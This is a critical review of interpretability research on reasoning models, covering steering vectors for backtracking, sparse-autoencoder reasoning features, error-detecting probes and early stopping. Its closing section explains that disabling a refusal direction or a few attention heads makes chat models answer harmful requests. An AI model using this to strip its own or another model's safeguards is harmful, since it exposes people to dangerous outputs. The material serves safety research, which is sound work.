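Venhoff and colleagues built their vectors in distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, smaller models trained on R1's solutions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 tasks in ten categories, from formal logic to creative problem solving, and GPT-4o labelled the distilled models' chains of thought on these tasks. The researchers built vectors for four labels: backtracking (dropping one approach for another), expressing uncertainty, testing an idea on an example, and bringing in outside knowledge.

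For each labelled stretch, they averaged the activations over up to ten tokens. They included the token just before the stretch, where the model is about to switch to the new behaviour. They then subtracted the average over the whole dataset, which gave one candidate vector per behaviour and layer.

The researchers chose the layer using attribution patching, which estimates a patch's effect from gradients. They treated the candidate vector as the change in the activation and estimated how far it would move the next-token probabilities. They averaged the absolute value of this estimate over all stretches and picked the layer with the highest average, excluding early layers, where the vectors mostly resembled particular tokens. For backtracking, they picked layer 12 in the Llama model with 8 billion parameters and layer 29 in the Qwen model with 14 billion.

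The score counts any change in the prediction, including one that makes the habit less likely, so it shows which layers the vector has influence in but not what that influence is. The paper also leaves some doubt about what the code computed. It suggests measuring the change with KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If the divergence is measured from the unaltered output, its slope at the unaltered activation is zero.

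The steering test on 50 new tasks doesn't depend on that detail. Adding a vector increased the share of tokens that showed the habit, and subtracting it reduced the share. These vectors therefore pass the held-out and reversed-sign tests for control of a habit. The effect on answer quality is unknown, because the experiment measured only the labels and cut each response off at 1,000 tokens, before many chains of thought would have finished.

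### Steering a base model into reasoning

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) examined whether a backtracking direction already exists in a base model, which is a language model not yet trained to reason or follow instructions. The study computed one vector from a base model's activations and another from those of the reasoning model trained from it. Both vectors made the reasoning model backtrack, about equally well, but neither had this effect on the base model. The direction thus seems to exist before reasoning training, but only the trained model uses it to start backtracking.

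Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, got base models to do more by choosing the moment of each intervention. Their method has three stages:

1. They train a very small sparse autoencoder on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. It has only 5 to 15 features in the final versions, and each feature stands for a type of reasoning step.
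2. They run the reasoning model's solutions through the base model and find the tokens where the two models would write something different. For each type of step, they train a vector that makes the base model more likely to write the reasoning model's token. A small network learns how strongly to apply it.
3. The base model then solves new problems with the reasoning model running alongside. Where the two agree on the next token, the base model writes it unaided. Where they disagree, the reasoning model's autoencoder selects a type of step, and the system adds the matching vector to the base model's activations.

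The result is a hybrid, and its success is the share of the gap in accuracy that it closes:

$$R = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning} - \text{base}}$$

The table gives MATH-500 accuracy in per cent for seven of the nine pairs. ORZ is Open-Reasoner-Zero, a family of models made by applying reinforcement learning directly to base models.

| Base model | Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning | Gap closed |
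|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ORZ-7B | Reinforcement | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ-32B | Reinforcement | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | Distillation | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 14.8 |
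| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14.3 |

Across three maths benchmarks, the hybrids closed an average of 76% of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning. The paper reports 11% for distilled models, but that figure matches its results only if QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training, is counted as distilled. The average for the four purely distilled models is 8.5%.

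Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it could already perform, while distillation teaches it new ones. The best evidence comes from the three pairs that share Qwen2.5-32B, where steering gained 20.7 points with ORZ and about 5.4 with each of the other two. They acknowledge that their way of training vectors may just work poorly for distilled models.

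The distilled models' scores also look high. R1-Distill-1.5B gets 93.4% here with at most 2,048 tokens per solution, whereas the study of Integrated Policy Gradient measured the same model at 60.6% with about 4,000. An inflated score would widen the gap and make the hybrid look worse. Inflation can't explain the difference at 32 billion parameters, though, because R1-Distill-32B would have to score only about 70% for its hybrid to match ORZ's 59.8%.

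Random controls on two of the ORZ pairs support the method. The full hybrid closed about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH-500. Choosing the type of step at random reduced this to 20–28%, and replacing the trained vectors with random ones made both models perform worse than with no steering. Intervening at random tokens closed 28% of the gap for the larger model but made the smaller one worse.

The base model still has help from the reasoning model, which processes every token and marks where its own output would differ. The ORZ hybrids steer only 5% to 12% of tokens, which the researchers argue is too few to convey an answer. But these tokens are where the two models' solutions would diverge, so they may have an effect far out of proportion to their number.

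### Ranking features by reasoning words

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) looked for features of an ordinary, large sparse autoencoder that are active when a model hesitates or reconsiders. They compared DeepSeek-R1's solutions with reference solutions to the same problems, listed the words that R1 used much more often, and removed those that are common in books. From the rest they chose ten "reasoning words", like those in "but wait" or "alternatively".

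Their ReasonScore measures how strongly a feature concentrates its activity around these words:

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{\text{near}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{near}}}\, H_i^{0.7} - \frac{\mu_i^{\text{far}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{far}}}$$

Here $\mu_i^{\text{near}}$ is the average activity of feature $i$ from two tokens before a reasoning word to three tokens after it, and $\mu_i^{\text{far}}$ is its average everywhere else. The entropy $H_i$ is 1 if the feature is equally active around all ten words and 0 if it is active around only one, so a feature that detects only the word "wait" gets a low score.

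The researchers applied the score to the 65,536 features of an autoencoder for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They inspected the 200 highest-scoring features by hand and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then amplified each of the 46 separately on MATH-500. They ran two further tests on the nine that helped most and on feature 3942, which shortened the responses. The table shows six of the eight conditions they report. Each answer is the majority vote of four attempts, and lengths are in thousands of tokens.

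| Amplified feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | AIME length | MATH-500 length | GPQA length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 12.4 | 3.9 | 7.9 |
| 4395 | 56.7% | 95.4% | 52.0% | 14.7 | 4.1 | 8.5 |
| 16441 | 60.0% | 95.0% | 54.0% | 14.0 | 4.1 | 8.3 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 14.1 | 4.7 | 9.0 |
| 61104 | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 12.0 | 3.6 | 7.5 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 11.1 | 3.4 | 6.7 |

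The paper's abstract reports a gain of 2.2 points together with responses that are 20.5% longer, but these figures come from different features. Feature 4395 raised the MATH-500 score by 2.2 points and made responses about 5% longer, while feature 16778 made responses 20.5% longer with a gain of 0.8 points. The largest gain on AIME, 13.4 points, came from feature 61104, which made responses slightly shorter on all three tests. Longer reasoning therefore can't explain all the improvements.

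The gains are modest. On AIME, the model solved 20 of the 30 problems with the best feature, up from 16 without steering. The 2.2-point gain on MATH-500 is 11 problems, and the researchers had used that benchmark to choose among the 46 features. Six of the seven reported features improved all three scores, which looks more convincing than any one result, but every comparison uses the same unsteered run. If that run scored low by chance, every feature would look good. The table also includes no randomly chosen features for comparison, and random neurons were enough to raise most scores in the Integrated Policy Gradient experiments.

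### Longer and shorter chains of thought

Reasoning models sometimes write too little. Sun, Yan and Weng (2025) found in *ThinkEdit* that distilled R1 models were less accurate than usual when their chains of thought were very short, by about 20% on the hardest level of the MATH problems. To find a direction for length, they compared average activations over chains of more than 1,000 tokens with those over chains of fewer than 100, all on school maths problems.

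Steering along this direction changed the length of reasoning in all three models tested. Steering towards short reasoning always lowered accuracy. On GSM8K, steering towards long reasoning raised accuracy by about 10% in the 8-billion-parameter model but lowered it by about 10% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On the hardest MATH problems, it had no clear benefit, and very long reasoning often lowered accuracy.

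To make a permanent change, Sun and colleagues scored each attention head by how far its average output on short chains pointed towards short reasoning:

$$s_h = \langle \bar{C}^h, -\hat{v} \rangle$$

Here $\bar{C}^h$ is the head's average contribution to the residual stream, and $\hat{v}$ is the direction for long reasoning, rescaled to length 1. About 2% of heads stood out, mostly in the middle layers. ThinkEdit removes the part of these heads' output that lies along $\hat{v}$, and leaves the rest unchanged, by changing each head's output matrix to $W_O^h(I - \hat{v}\hat{v}^\top)$.

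The edit changes 0.1% of the model's weights. It raised accuracy by 2.43% overall and by 5.44% among short responses. The overall figure is safer to rely on because the edit can change which problems get a short response, and accuracy among short responses would rise if the harder problems moved out of that group.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, worked on the opposite problem, unnecessary hesitation. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the reasoning model trained from it. A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder but imitates what an MLP computes instead of rebuilding an activation. Hu and colleagues trained theirs to imitate only the change that reasoning training made to the MLP in each layer:

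$$\text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{reasoning}}(x)$$

Every feature of the adapter $T$ thus represents something the training added or altered. When the researchers put the base model's MLPs into the reasoning model without adapters, the resulting model showed little sign of reasoning, even though it kept all of the reasoning model's attention heads. With adapters, it wrote chains of thought of the usual length and typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy gain from reasoning training.

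A language model sorted 7,000 of the features by the text that activated them. Only 8.6% seemed related to reasoning behaviour, compared with 37% for technical content and 48% for general language. The researchers then traced the production of words such as "wait" back through the network to about 5,600 features, or 2.4% of the total. Removing these features shortened responses by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. This test used the model with adapters, which was already less accurate than the original. Suppressing the same features in the original reasoning model also shortened its responses but slightly reduced its accuracy.

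ThinkEdit's steering experiments and the adapters seem to give conflicting results on whether shorter reasoning does harm because they shorten different things. A direction that separates chains of under 100 tokens from chains of over 1,000 will affect how much of the solution the model works out. Hesitation features affect how often the model reconsiders what it has written, and most of that reconsidering doesn't change the answer.

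The downside of steering also depends on when it starts. Cheng and colleagues steered three models towards greater confidence, either from the first token or after 5,000 tokens. The table gives average changes over five benchmarks.

| Model | Length, from start | Accuracy, from start | Length, delayed | Accuracy, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | −15.2% | −2.3 points | −7.1% | −0.7 points |
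| Qwen3 32B | −8.4% | −0.4 points | −3.0% | +0.4 points |
| R1-Distill 32B | −20.0% | −1.2 points | −10.4% | −0.7 points |

Accuracy fell more on hard problems than the averages suggest. Olmo's accuracy on AIME 2026 fell from 80.8% to 75.8% with steering from the start, and to 79.2% with delayed steering. Confidence early on may stop the model from correcting a bad plan, while later it mostly stops the model from rechecking an answer.

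### Reasoning or the word "wait"?

All these methods use text in which reasoning and its typical vocabulary appear together. A feature that responds only to the word "wait" would separate reasoning text from other text very well. Amplifying it might make the model write "wait" more often, and a judge that labels reasoning habits from the text might then record more backtracking.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that sparse autoencoders favour such features. (This is a different team from the one that suppressed calculation heads.) They imagine an activation made up of a fixed cue, which is the same in all reasoning text, and a varied part spread over many directions. If the directions are at right angles, the autoencoder's sparsity penalty reduces the strength $h_i$ along each one to

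$$z_i = \text{sign}(h_i)\,\max(|h_i| - \lambda/2,\; 0)$$

Suppose the cue has strength 1 and the varied part has length 1, spread over 100 directions with strengths of roughly 0.1 each. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the formula subtracts 0.2 from every strength. The cue's strength falls to 0.8, and almost all the others fall to zero. By the paper's bound, at most about 5% of the varied part's squared length survives. This idealised calculation doesn't model how autoencoders learn, and Ma and colleagues use it only to motivate their tests.

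The researchers tested 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. In each, they took the 100 features whose activity differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text, and found the words that activated each feature most. When they inserted a few of these words into the ordinary text, between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active. This range includes features with small effects, and the researchers counted the strongest result from several ways of inserting words, which makes a positive result more likely. In the 14 main combinations, between 23% and 66% of the features showed a large effect.

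In one of the autoencoders, which Galichin and colleagues had trained, 77% of the features responded to inserted words on one dataset and 59% on the other. The effects were large for 46% and 25%, respectively.

The features that did not respond went through a second test. Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each feature might detect, then had up to ten rounds to write ordinary text that would activate it and paraphrases of reasoning text that would not. None of the 248 features tested this way met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of a worked solution.

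A score of 0 out of 248 is striking, but the standard is very strict. A capable model with ten rounds to search might find exceptions to almost any feature, even ones researchers regard as well understood. Running the same procedure on features for a simple concept would show how many of those survive. The researchers also tested only single features chosen by contrast, which may not include the 46 that Galichin and colleagues chose by hand. Ma and colleagues leave open that a feature may mix words with reasoning, or that reasoning may be spread over many features.

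What a feature does also has to be tested separately from what activates it. Ma and colleagues amplified only three features, all in Gemma-3-12B. None raised the model's score on AIME or GPQA, and one lowered its GPQA score from 37.9% to 13.6%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the steering was probably so strong that it stopped the model from answering properly. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether gentler steering affects reasoning.

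The comparisons with base models are stronger evidence against the objection. If a backtracking vector only raised the probability of "wait", it should probably do so in the base model too, but it did not. Galichin and colleagues also retrained autoencoders in stages to see when their 46 features appear. Only 4% were present when the base model read reasoning text, compared with 51% or 60% when the reasoning model read it. Features that only detect words should have appeared in both cases. But the method matches features by the angle between their directions, so it can miss a feature whose direction changed during training.

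Cheng and colleagues give the most direct reply, because they used no examples of backtracking to find a direction that controls it. After each answer a model proposed, they inserted the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and recorded the number the model would give. They took the difference of means between high-confidence and low-confidence cases as a confidence direction. For comparison, they built a second direction from the difference between a model's final proposal, after which it stops, and its earlier ones.

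In Qwen3 32B, subtracting the confidence direction raised the probability that the next word would be "Wait", "But" or similar by 0.42, and adding it lowered the probability by 0.22. Subtracting and adding the stopping direction had almost the same effects (0.40 and 0.24), although the two directions are nearly at right angles. In Olmo, the logit lens links the confidence direction to words such as "flawless" at one end and "questionable" at the other, but links the stopping direction to "However" and "But", as the objection would predict. The stopping direction also affects the confidence the model states much less than the confidence direction does.

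The confidence direction affected response length as well as the next word. Adding it from an intermediate proposal onwards made the three models write 1,323 fewer tokens on average and about four fewer proposals, with little loss of accuracy. Subtracting it added 2,511 tokens and nearly five proposals. A direction found without using backtracking words can therefore control backtracking, though this doesn't establish that it normally determines when the models stop. In R1-Distill 32B, the activation's position along the direction didn't correlate with whether the model stopped.

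Adding ordinary text can also lead a model to end its chain of thought. Cheng and colleagues compared adding a confident sentence after an intermediate answer with steering at a single token. The confident sentence raised the rate at which Qwen3 32B finished reasoning within 128 tokens by 27.3%, a neutral sentence raised it by 18.2%, and steering at the stronger of two settings raised it by 15.6%. The other two models also finished more often after the confident sentence than after steering. Steering was much better at preventing an immediate "Wait" in all three models.

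## Detecting a faulty reasoning step from the model's internals

Most of the experiments so far tried to improve a model's reasoning by changing its activations. NeuReasoner used activations only to detect faulty reasoning, and then changed the text. Once an error is detected, researchers can stop the model, discard its last step or ask for another attempt. Detection only requires activations that differ reliably between good and bad reasoning, whether or not they cause the error, and a classifier can combine hundreds of weak differences. It might therefore work even when a direction that separates right from wrong attempts fails to steer the model.

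### A graph for every step

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector called Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV). For each step that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct writes, CRV traces which internal parts of the model influenced which others, and uses the overall pattern to predict whether the step is wrong.

Ordinary MLPs make such a pattern hard to read, because so many of their neurons are active at once. The researchers therefore replaced every MLP in the model with a transcoder. The adapters that Hu and colleagues trained imitate only what reasoning training changed, but these transcoders imitate the whole MLP:

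$$z = \text{TopK}_{128}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) \approx W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the vector of 4,096 numbers that enters the MLP. Each transcoder has 131,072 features and keeps only the 128 most active at each token.

A feature $i$ adds its own fixed vector $d_i$ to the residual stream, scaled by its activation $z_i$. A feature $j$ in a later layer reads the stream through another fixed vector, $e_j$. Apart from normalisation, the direct contribution of $i$ to the input of $j$ at the same token is

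$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

For example, if $z_i$ is 3 and the dot product is 0.5, feature $i$ adds 1.5 to the input of feature $j$. Feature $i$ can also influence later tokens through attention heads, in which case the calculation treats the attention pattern as fixed.

The nodes of an attribution graph are the input tokens, the active features and up to ten likely next tokens, and the edges are these contributions between them. CRV builds one graph at the last token of each step, working backwards from the output, and keeps the nodes and edges that account for about 80% of the influence on the output.

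The classifier uses only summary numbers, not the identities of the active features. These numbers include the size of the graph, the entropy of the next-token prediction, the average and maximum activation, the number of active features in each layer, and measures of how the graph is connected, such as the shortest path from an input token to the output. A set of small decision trees uses them to estimate the probability that the step is wrong.

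### How well the graphs reveal errors

The researchers tested CRV on Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K. A larger Llama model labelled each step, and for the Boolean and arithmetic expressions a program also had to confirm the label. They discarded the steps after the first error in each solution, because it is unclear whether a valid calculation that uses an earlier wrong number counts as correct. The table gives the AUROC of CRV and of the best method in each competing group.

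| Task | Share of steps that are wrong | Output probabilities | Trained probe | Other hidden-state method | CRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.2% | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

CRV performs best on every task, but the probes look suspiciously weak. They read activations averaged over the whole step, and on two of the three tasks the best linear probe read the token embeddings, before any layer had processed them. A probe on the transcoder features would be a better comparison because it would show whether the graph adds anything beyond the features themselves. In CRV's ablation test on arithmetic, removing the measures of the graph's wiring lowered the AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.91, while removing the statistics on activation and influence lowered it to 0.88.

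Simpler cues may also contribute to CRV's performance. The labelling rules for GSM8K counted introductory phrases and accurate restatements as correct steps, so a classifier can score better by recognising steps in which little could go wrong. Zhao and colleagues do not compare CRV with a classifier given only the length and position of each step. On GSM8K, a graph built before the model wrote the step worked as well as one built afterwards, which suggests that CRV is partly detecting how likely the next step is to go wrong. On arithmetic, the graph built afterwards was clearly better (0.92 against 0.86).

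An AUROC of 0.92 also sounds more useful than it is, because errors are so rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of steps that are wrong, $t$ the share of wrong steps that the detector catches and $f$ the share of correct steps that it flags by mistake. The share of its warnings that are justified is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

To catch 95% of the arithmetic errors, CRV has to flag 37% of the correct steps. In 10,000 steps containing 120 errors, it would catch 114 of them and raise about 3,660 false alarms, so only 3% of its warnings would be correct. A stricter threshold would give fewer false alarms but miss more errors. Rewriting every flagged step would be safe only if rewriting rarely introduced errors into correct steps.

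The classifier also transfers poorly between tasks. It reached an AUROC of 0.57 on GSM8K when trained on arithmetic, and 0.44, worse than chance, when trained on Boolean expressions. Of the six transfers between tasks, only the one from arithmetic to Boolean expressions beat the best output-based method, by 0.62 to 0.59. A classifier trained on all three tasks did about as well as the single-task classifiers on arithmetic and GSM8K, but reached only 0.65 on Boolean expressions. CRV therefore seems to need labelled errors from the kind of task it will monitor. It also needs orders of magnitude more compute than the other methods, and the researchers present it as a research tool, not one for everyday use.

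### Two repaired steps

The paper shows two cases in which changing one feature corrected an error. In the first, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of first adding the other 7. CRV flagged this step, and the most informative summary numbers reflected an unusually strong activation in a late layer. The researchers traced it to a feature in the last layer associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and then reached the right answer, 147.

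In the second case, the expression was −(5 + (4 × 9)). The model computed 41, then subtracted it from −1 and answered −42. Amplifying a multiplication feature made it multiply −1 by 41 instead.

Zhao and colleagues call these repairs exploratory. They do not report a success rate, the effect of changing random features, or the effect on steps that were already correct. The feature zeroed in the first repair is in the last layer, like some of the heads steered in *COMPASS*, so zeroing it may only have made the word "Multiply" less likely. Banning that word at the start of the step would test this.

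In both cases, CRV identified the bad step, but repairing it required people to interpret the feature and decide whether to weaken or strengthen it. They had to suppress multiplication in one expression and promote it in the other, so no fixed change to multiplication features would have corrected both.

### The heads behind each choice in a deduction

CRV classifies each step as a whole, although a step can go wrong in several places. In a logic puzzle, the model may pick a premise that hasn't been established, or a rule that doesn't apply. In *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (May 2026), Nguyen, Dang and Inoue looked for the attention heads behind these separate choices in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Phi-4 and two Qwen3 models.

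The puzzles list facts, such as A and F, and rules for deriving new ones. Worked examples lead the models to write each step in a fixed symbolic notation. Most of the tokens that the models gave a probability below 0.8 were ones that chose which premise to use, whether to add another premise, or which rule to apply.

For each choice, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed in a fact or in one or two rules, so that a different token became correct. They used activation patching, copying one head's activation at a time from the original run into the altered one. Restoring activations at the changed text identifies heads that read it, while restoring them at the token just before the choice identifies heads that help make the choice. The researchers also wrote pairs that differed in the order in which the worked examples explore the facts, to find heads that pick up the search strategy.

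They also used path patching, which measures what one head passes to another. They corrupted an earlier head, recorded how a later head's output changed, and inserted only that change into a clean run. If the probability of the correct token fell, the later head depended on information from the earlier one.

Heads that read facts and rules were mostly in earlier layers than heads that made choices. In Llama, restoring a single head raised the probability of the correct rule by more than 30 percentage points on average. Several heads had more than one role. Three of these heads, in layers 10 and 11, read facts, rules and the conditions of rules.

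Removing the top heads for all three choices, about 3% of the total, reduced the accuracy of reasoning steps on the synthetic puzzles to nearly zero. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads reduced it far less. Removing the top heads also lowered accuracy on two established logic benchmarks that the researchers had not used to find them. Without these heads, Phi-4 did no better than guessing, scoring 44.6% on ProntoQA, which has two possible answers, and 29.2% on ProofWriter, which has three.

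The heads therefore generalise to new puzzles, but all these tests used the same symbolic notation. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not extend to reasoning in ordinary prose. The heads are also not specific to logic. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, removing the heads for one choice did about as much harm as removing random heads, but removing all of them did clearly more harm. The paper describes this loss as slight in its introduction but substantial in its results section.

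The study shows which parts of the model to examine, but it doesn't test whether their activity reveals a mistake. Such a test would have to compare the activity of, say, the premise-selecting heads between steps with right premises and steps with wrong ones.

### Stopping once the answer looks right

Stopping a model early is much easier than repairing a step, because the model has often already written the answer. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a probe to decide when to accept that answer. They split each chain of thought at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and had Gemini 2.0 Flash find and check the intermediate answer in each part. The probe reads the last-layer activation at the end of a part and estimates the probability that the part's answer is right.

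In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 on MATH, 0.82 on GSM8K and 0.67 on a set of logic questions. On MATH, the probe was also used to stop the model at the first intermediate answer whose estimated probability of being correct passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the model used 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% without early stopping. With a threshold of 0.9, it used 19% fewer tokens with no change in accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers was less accurate than using the probe, at about 82.5% compared with 87.4% for a similar number of tokens.

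When collecting their data, Zhang and colleagues discarded every example the model had not finished within 30,000 tokens, which is a weakness of the study. This matters little for the model and benchmark in the stopping experiment, since 491 of the 500 test problems remained. But for the smallest model on the logic questions, only 762 of about 1,000 training examples remained, although some may have dropped out for other reasons. The stopping experiment had a stricter limit of 10,000 tokens, and in describing it, they don't explain how they counted runs that reached this limit.

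On hard problems, unfinished runs can use most of the tokens. Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation*, gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 200 AIME problems with a limit of 10,000 tokens. The model finished 56.5% of them, and got 96.5% of those and 11.5% of the rest right. Leaving out the unfinished runs would raise the measured accuracy from 59.5% to 96.5% and exclude about 65% of the tokens used. These are also the runs that would be most useful for a monitor to stop, but a probe could hardly recognise them early. After 150 tokens, the best of 28 layers gave an AUROC of only 0.61.

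A threshold chosen on one task can also be unreliable on another. When Zhang and colleagues applied their MATH probe to AIME, it still ranked answers fairly well (an AUROC of 0.76), but its probabilities were off by 28 points on average, compared with 3 points on MATH. With errors that large, a threshold of 0.9 no longer ensures that about 90% of the accepted answers are right. *TERMINATOR* (2026) raises a similar objection to thresholds calibrated on examples from one task.

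Later results differ on whether hidden states are the best signal for when to stop reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a probe on DeepSeek-R1 saved 68% of tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original performance. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that its probe beat cutting every chain of thought at a fixed percentage of its length. But in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026), a linear probe saved 14.1% of tokens on MATH-500, about the same as a fixed token limit (13.7%) and much less than a rule that read provisional answers (25.2%). The probe did better than that rule only when obtaining those answers took a lot of computation.

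Stopping the reasoning early can also occasionally rescue an answer. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that correctness sometimes declined as reasoning continued, by more than random variation between samples would explain. But the possible gain in accuracy is small. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026), an oracle that knew the right answers and stopped each chain at the best point raised accuracy by 1.8 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.5 points for one with 7 billion, while saving 39% of tokens. None of the practical stopping rules tested in that paper improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. A forced stop also may not end the reasoning, since Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues found models that continued their derivations inside their final answers.

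### What the next action requires

Diagnosis needs less from an attribution than steering does, but how much less depends on what happens after the warning. Stopping the model requires only a good estimate that further reasoning won't help. *Prune to Probe* (2026) makes this estimate by briefly suppressing activations linked to continued reasoning and checking whether the model's decision is stable. If it isn't, the model continues its original reasoning. The paper warns that a stable decision may still be wrong.

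Going back to repair a solution requires knowing where it failed. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested whether probes can find that point in wrong solutions by Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They had the models continue from many points in each solution and measured the share $V_t$ of continuations from step $t$ that reached the right answer. The best chance at that step or any later one is

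$$V_t^* = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}$$

The solution is lost at the first step where $V_t^*$ is 0.1 or less. If it is that low before the model takes any steps, the problem is probably too hard for the model. If it never falls that low, another attempt might well succeed. Otherwise, a particular step ruined a solution that could still have worked. This criterion differs from CRV's definition of an error, because a model may notice an invalid step and correct it later.

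A probe trained to predict whether the final answer is right had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, only slightly better than the 0.77 to 0.78 of a classifier that used simple features of the text. The probe did worst on solutions that a single step had ruined, where going back to an earlier step would be most useful. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it rated 81% of these solutions as more likely right than wrong, compared with 47% of those in which another attempt might succeed.

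No single probe was better at finding the faulty step than a rule that guessed a late step using only the solution's length. For the smaller model, a probe trained specifically for this task did not beat the rule in any of ten runs.

Transcoder features did help with a different question, whether the problem was too hard from the start or the model had lost a workable solution. A classifier using them beat the best method without hidden states by 0.055 in AUROC for the larger model and 0.049 for the smaller one. It also beat the same classifier using ordinary activations. Subhnil and colleagues had set 0.05 in advance as the minimum improvement that would count, so only the larger model's result met the threshold. The classifier works only on finished solutions already known to be wrong. It could help decide whether going back is worthwhile, but not which step to go back to.

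## Components behind refusing and answering harmful requests

Refusal, like backtracking, should be easier to steer than a reasoning error, because most refusals sound alike and a model usually commits to one in its first few words. The hard part is refusing the right requests. A model that refuses everything is safe and useless, so a steering experiment needs two numbers: the share $R$ of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the share $F$ of harmless ones that it refuses by mistake. If a test contains equal numbers of both, the share of requests that the model handles correctly is

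$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{R + (1 - F)}{2}$$

Raising $R$ and $F$ by the same amount does not change accuracy. Several of the main experiments report only one of the two.

### One direction and a few heads

Two papers from 2024 shaped this research. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) computed the difference between chat models' average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, and concluded that refusal depends on this one direction. Adding this direction to the models' activations made them refuse harmless instructions. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) traced much of refusal to a small number of attention heads. Disabling the direction or the heads makes a model much less likely to refuse harmful requests. Models fine-tuned from the same base model shared some of these heads, which suggests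 that safety training builds partly on what is already in the base model. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) also found safety concentrated in a few heads, and examined whether developers could spread it over more of them to make it harder to defeat.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarises two findings from 2025 that complicate earlier accounts. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing, so a model may still represent a request as harmful while it answers.

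### Scoring heads by a whole reply

Refusals can be recognised by their opening words, but flattery or a poetic style is spread over an entire reply. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method, Generative Causal Mediation (GCM), for finding the attention heads behind such qualities. GCM starts from pairs of prompts that differ in a word or so. In one pair, the user asks for a critique of a haiku and says either "I love this haiku" or "I hate this haiku". The model's own replies to the two prompts, each about 128 tokens long, serve as reference texts.

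To score a head $Z$, the researchers run the model on the original prompt $p_o$ but replace the head's output with its output $z_c$ from the contrasting prompt. They then compare the probabilities of the two complete replies:

$$s(Z) = \log \pi(r_c \mid p_o,\, Z \leftarrow z_c) - \log \pi(r_o \mid p_o,\, Z \leftarrow z_c)$$

Here $r_o$ is the reply to the original prompt and $r_c$ is the reply to the contrasting one. Small effects add up over a long reply, so a head that raises the log-probability of each of 128 tokens by 0.02 raises the log-probability of the whole reply by 2.56. A full indirect effect would also subtract the same difference computed without the patch, but that amount is identical for every head, so leaving it out doesn't change the ranking.

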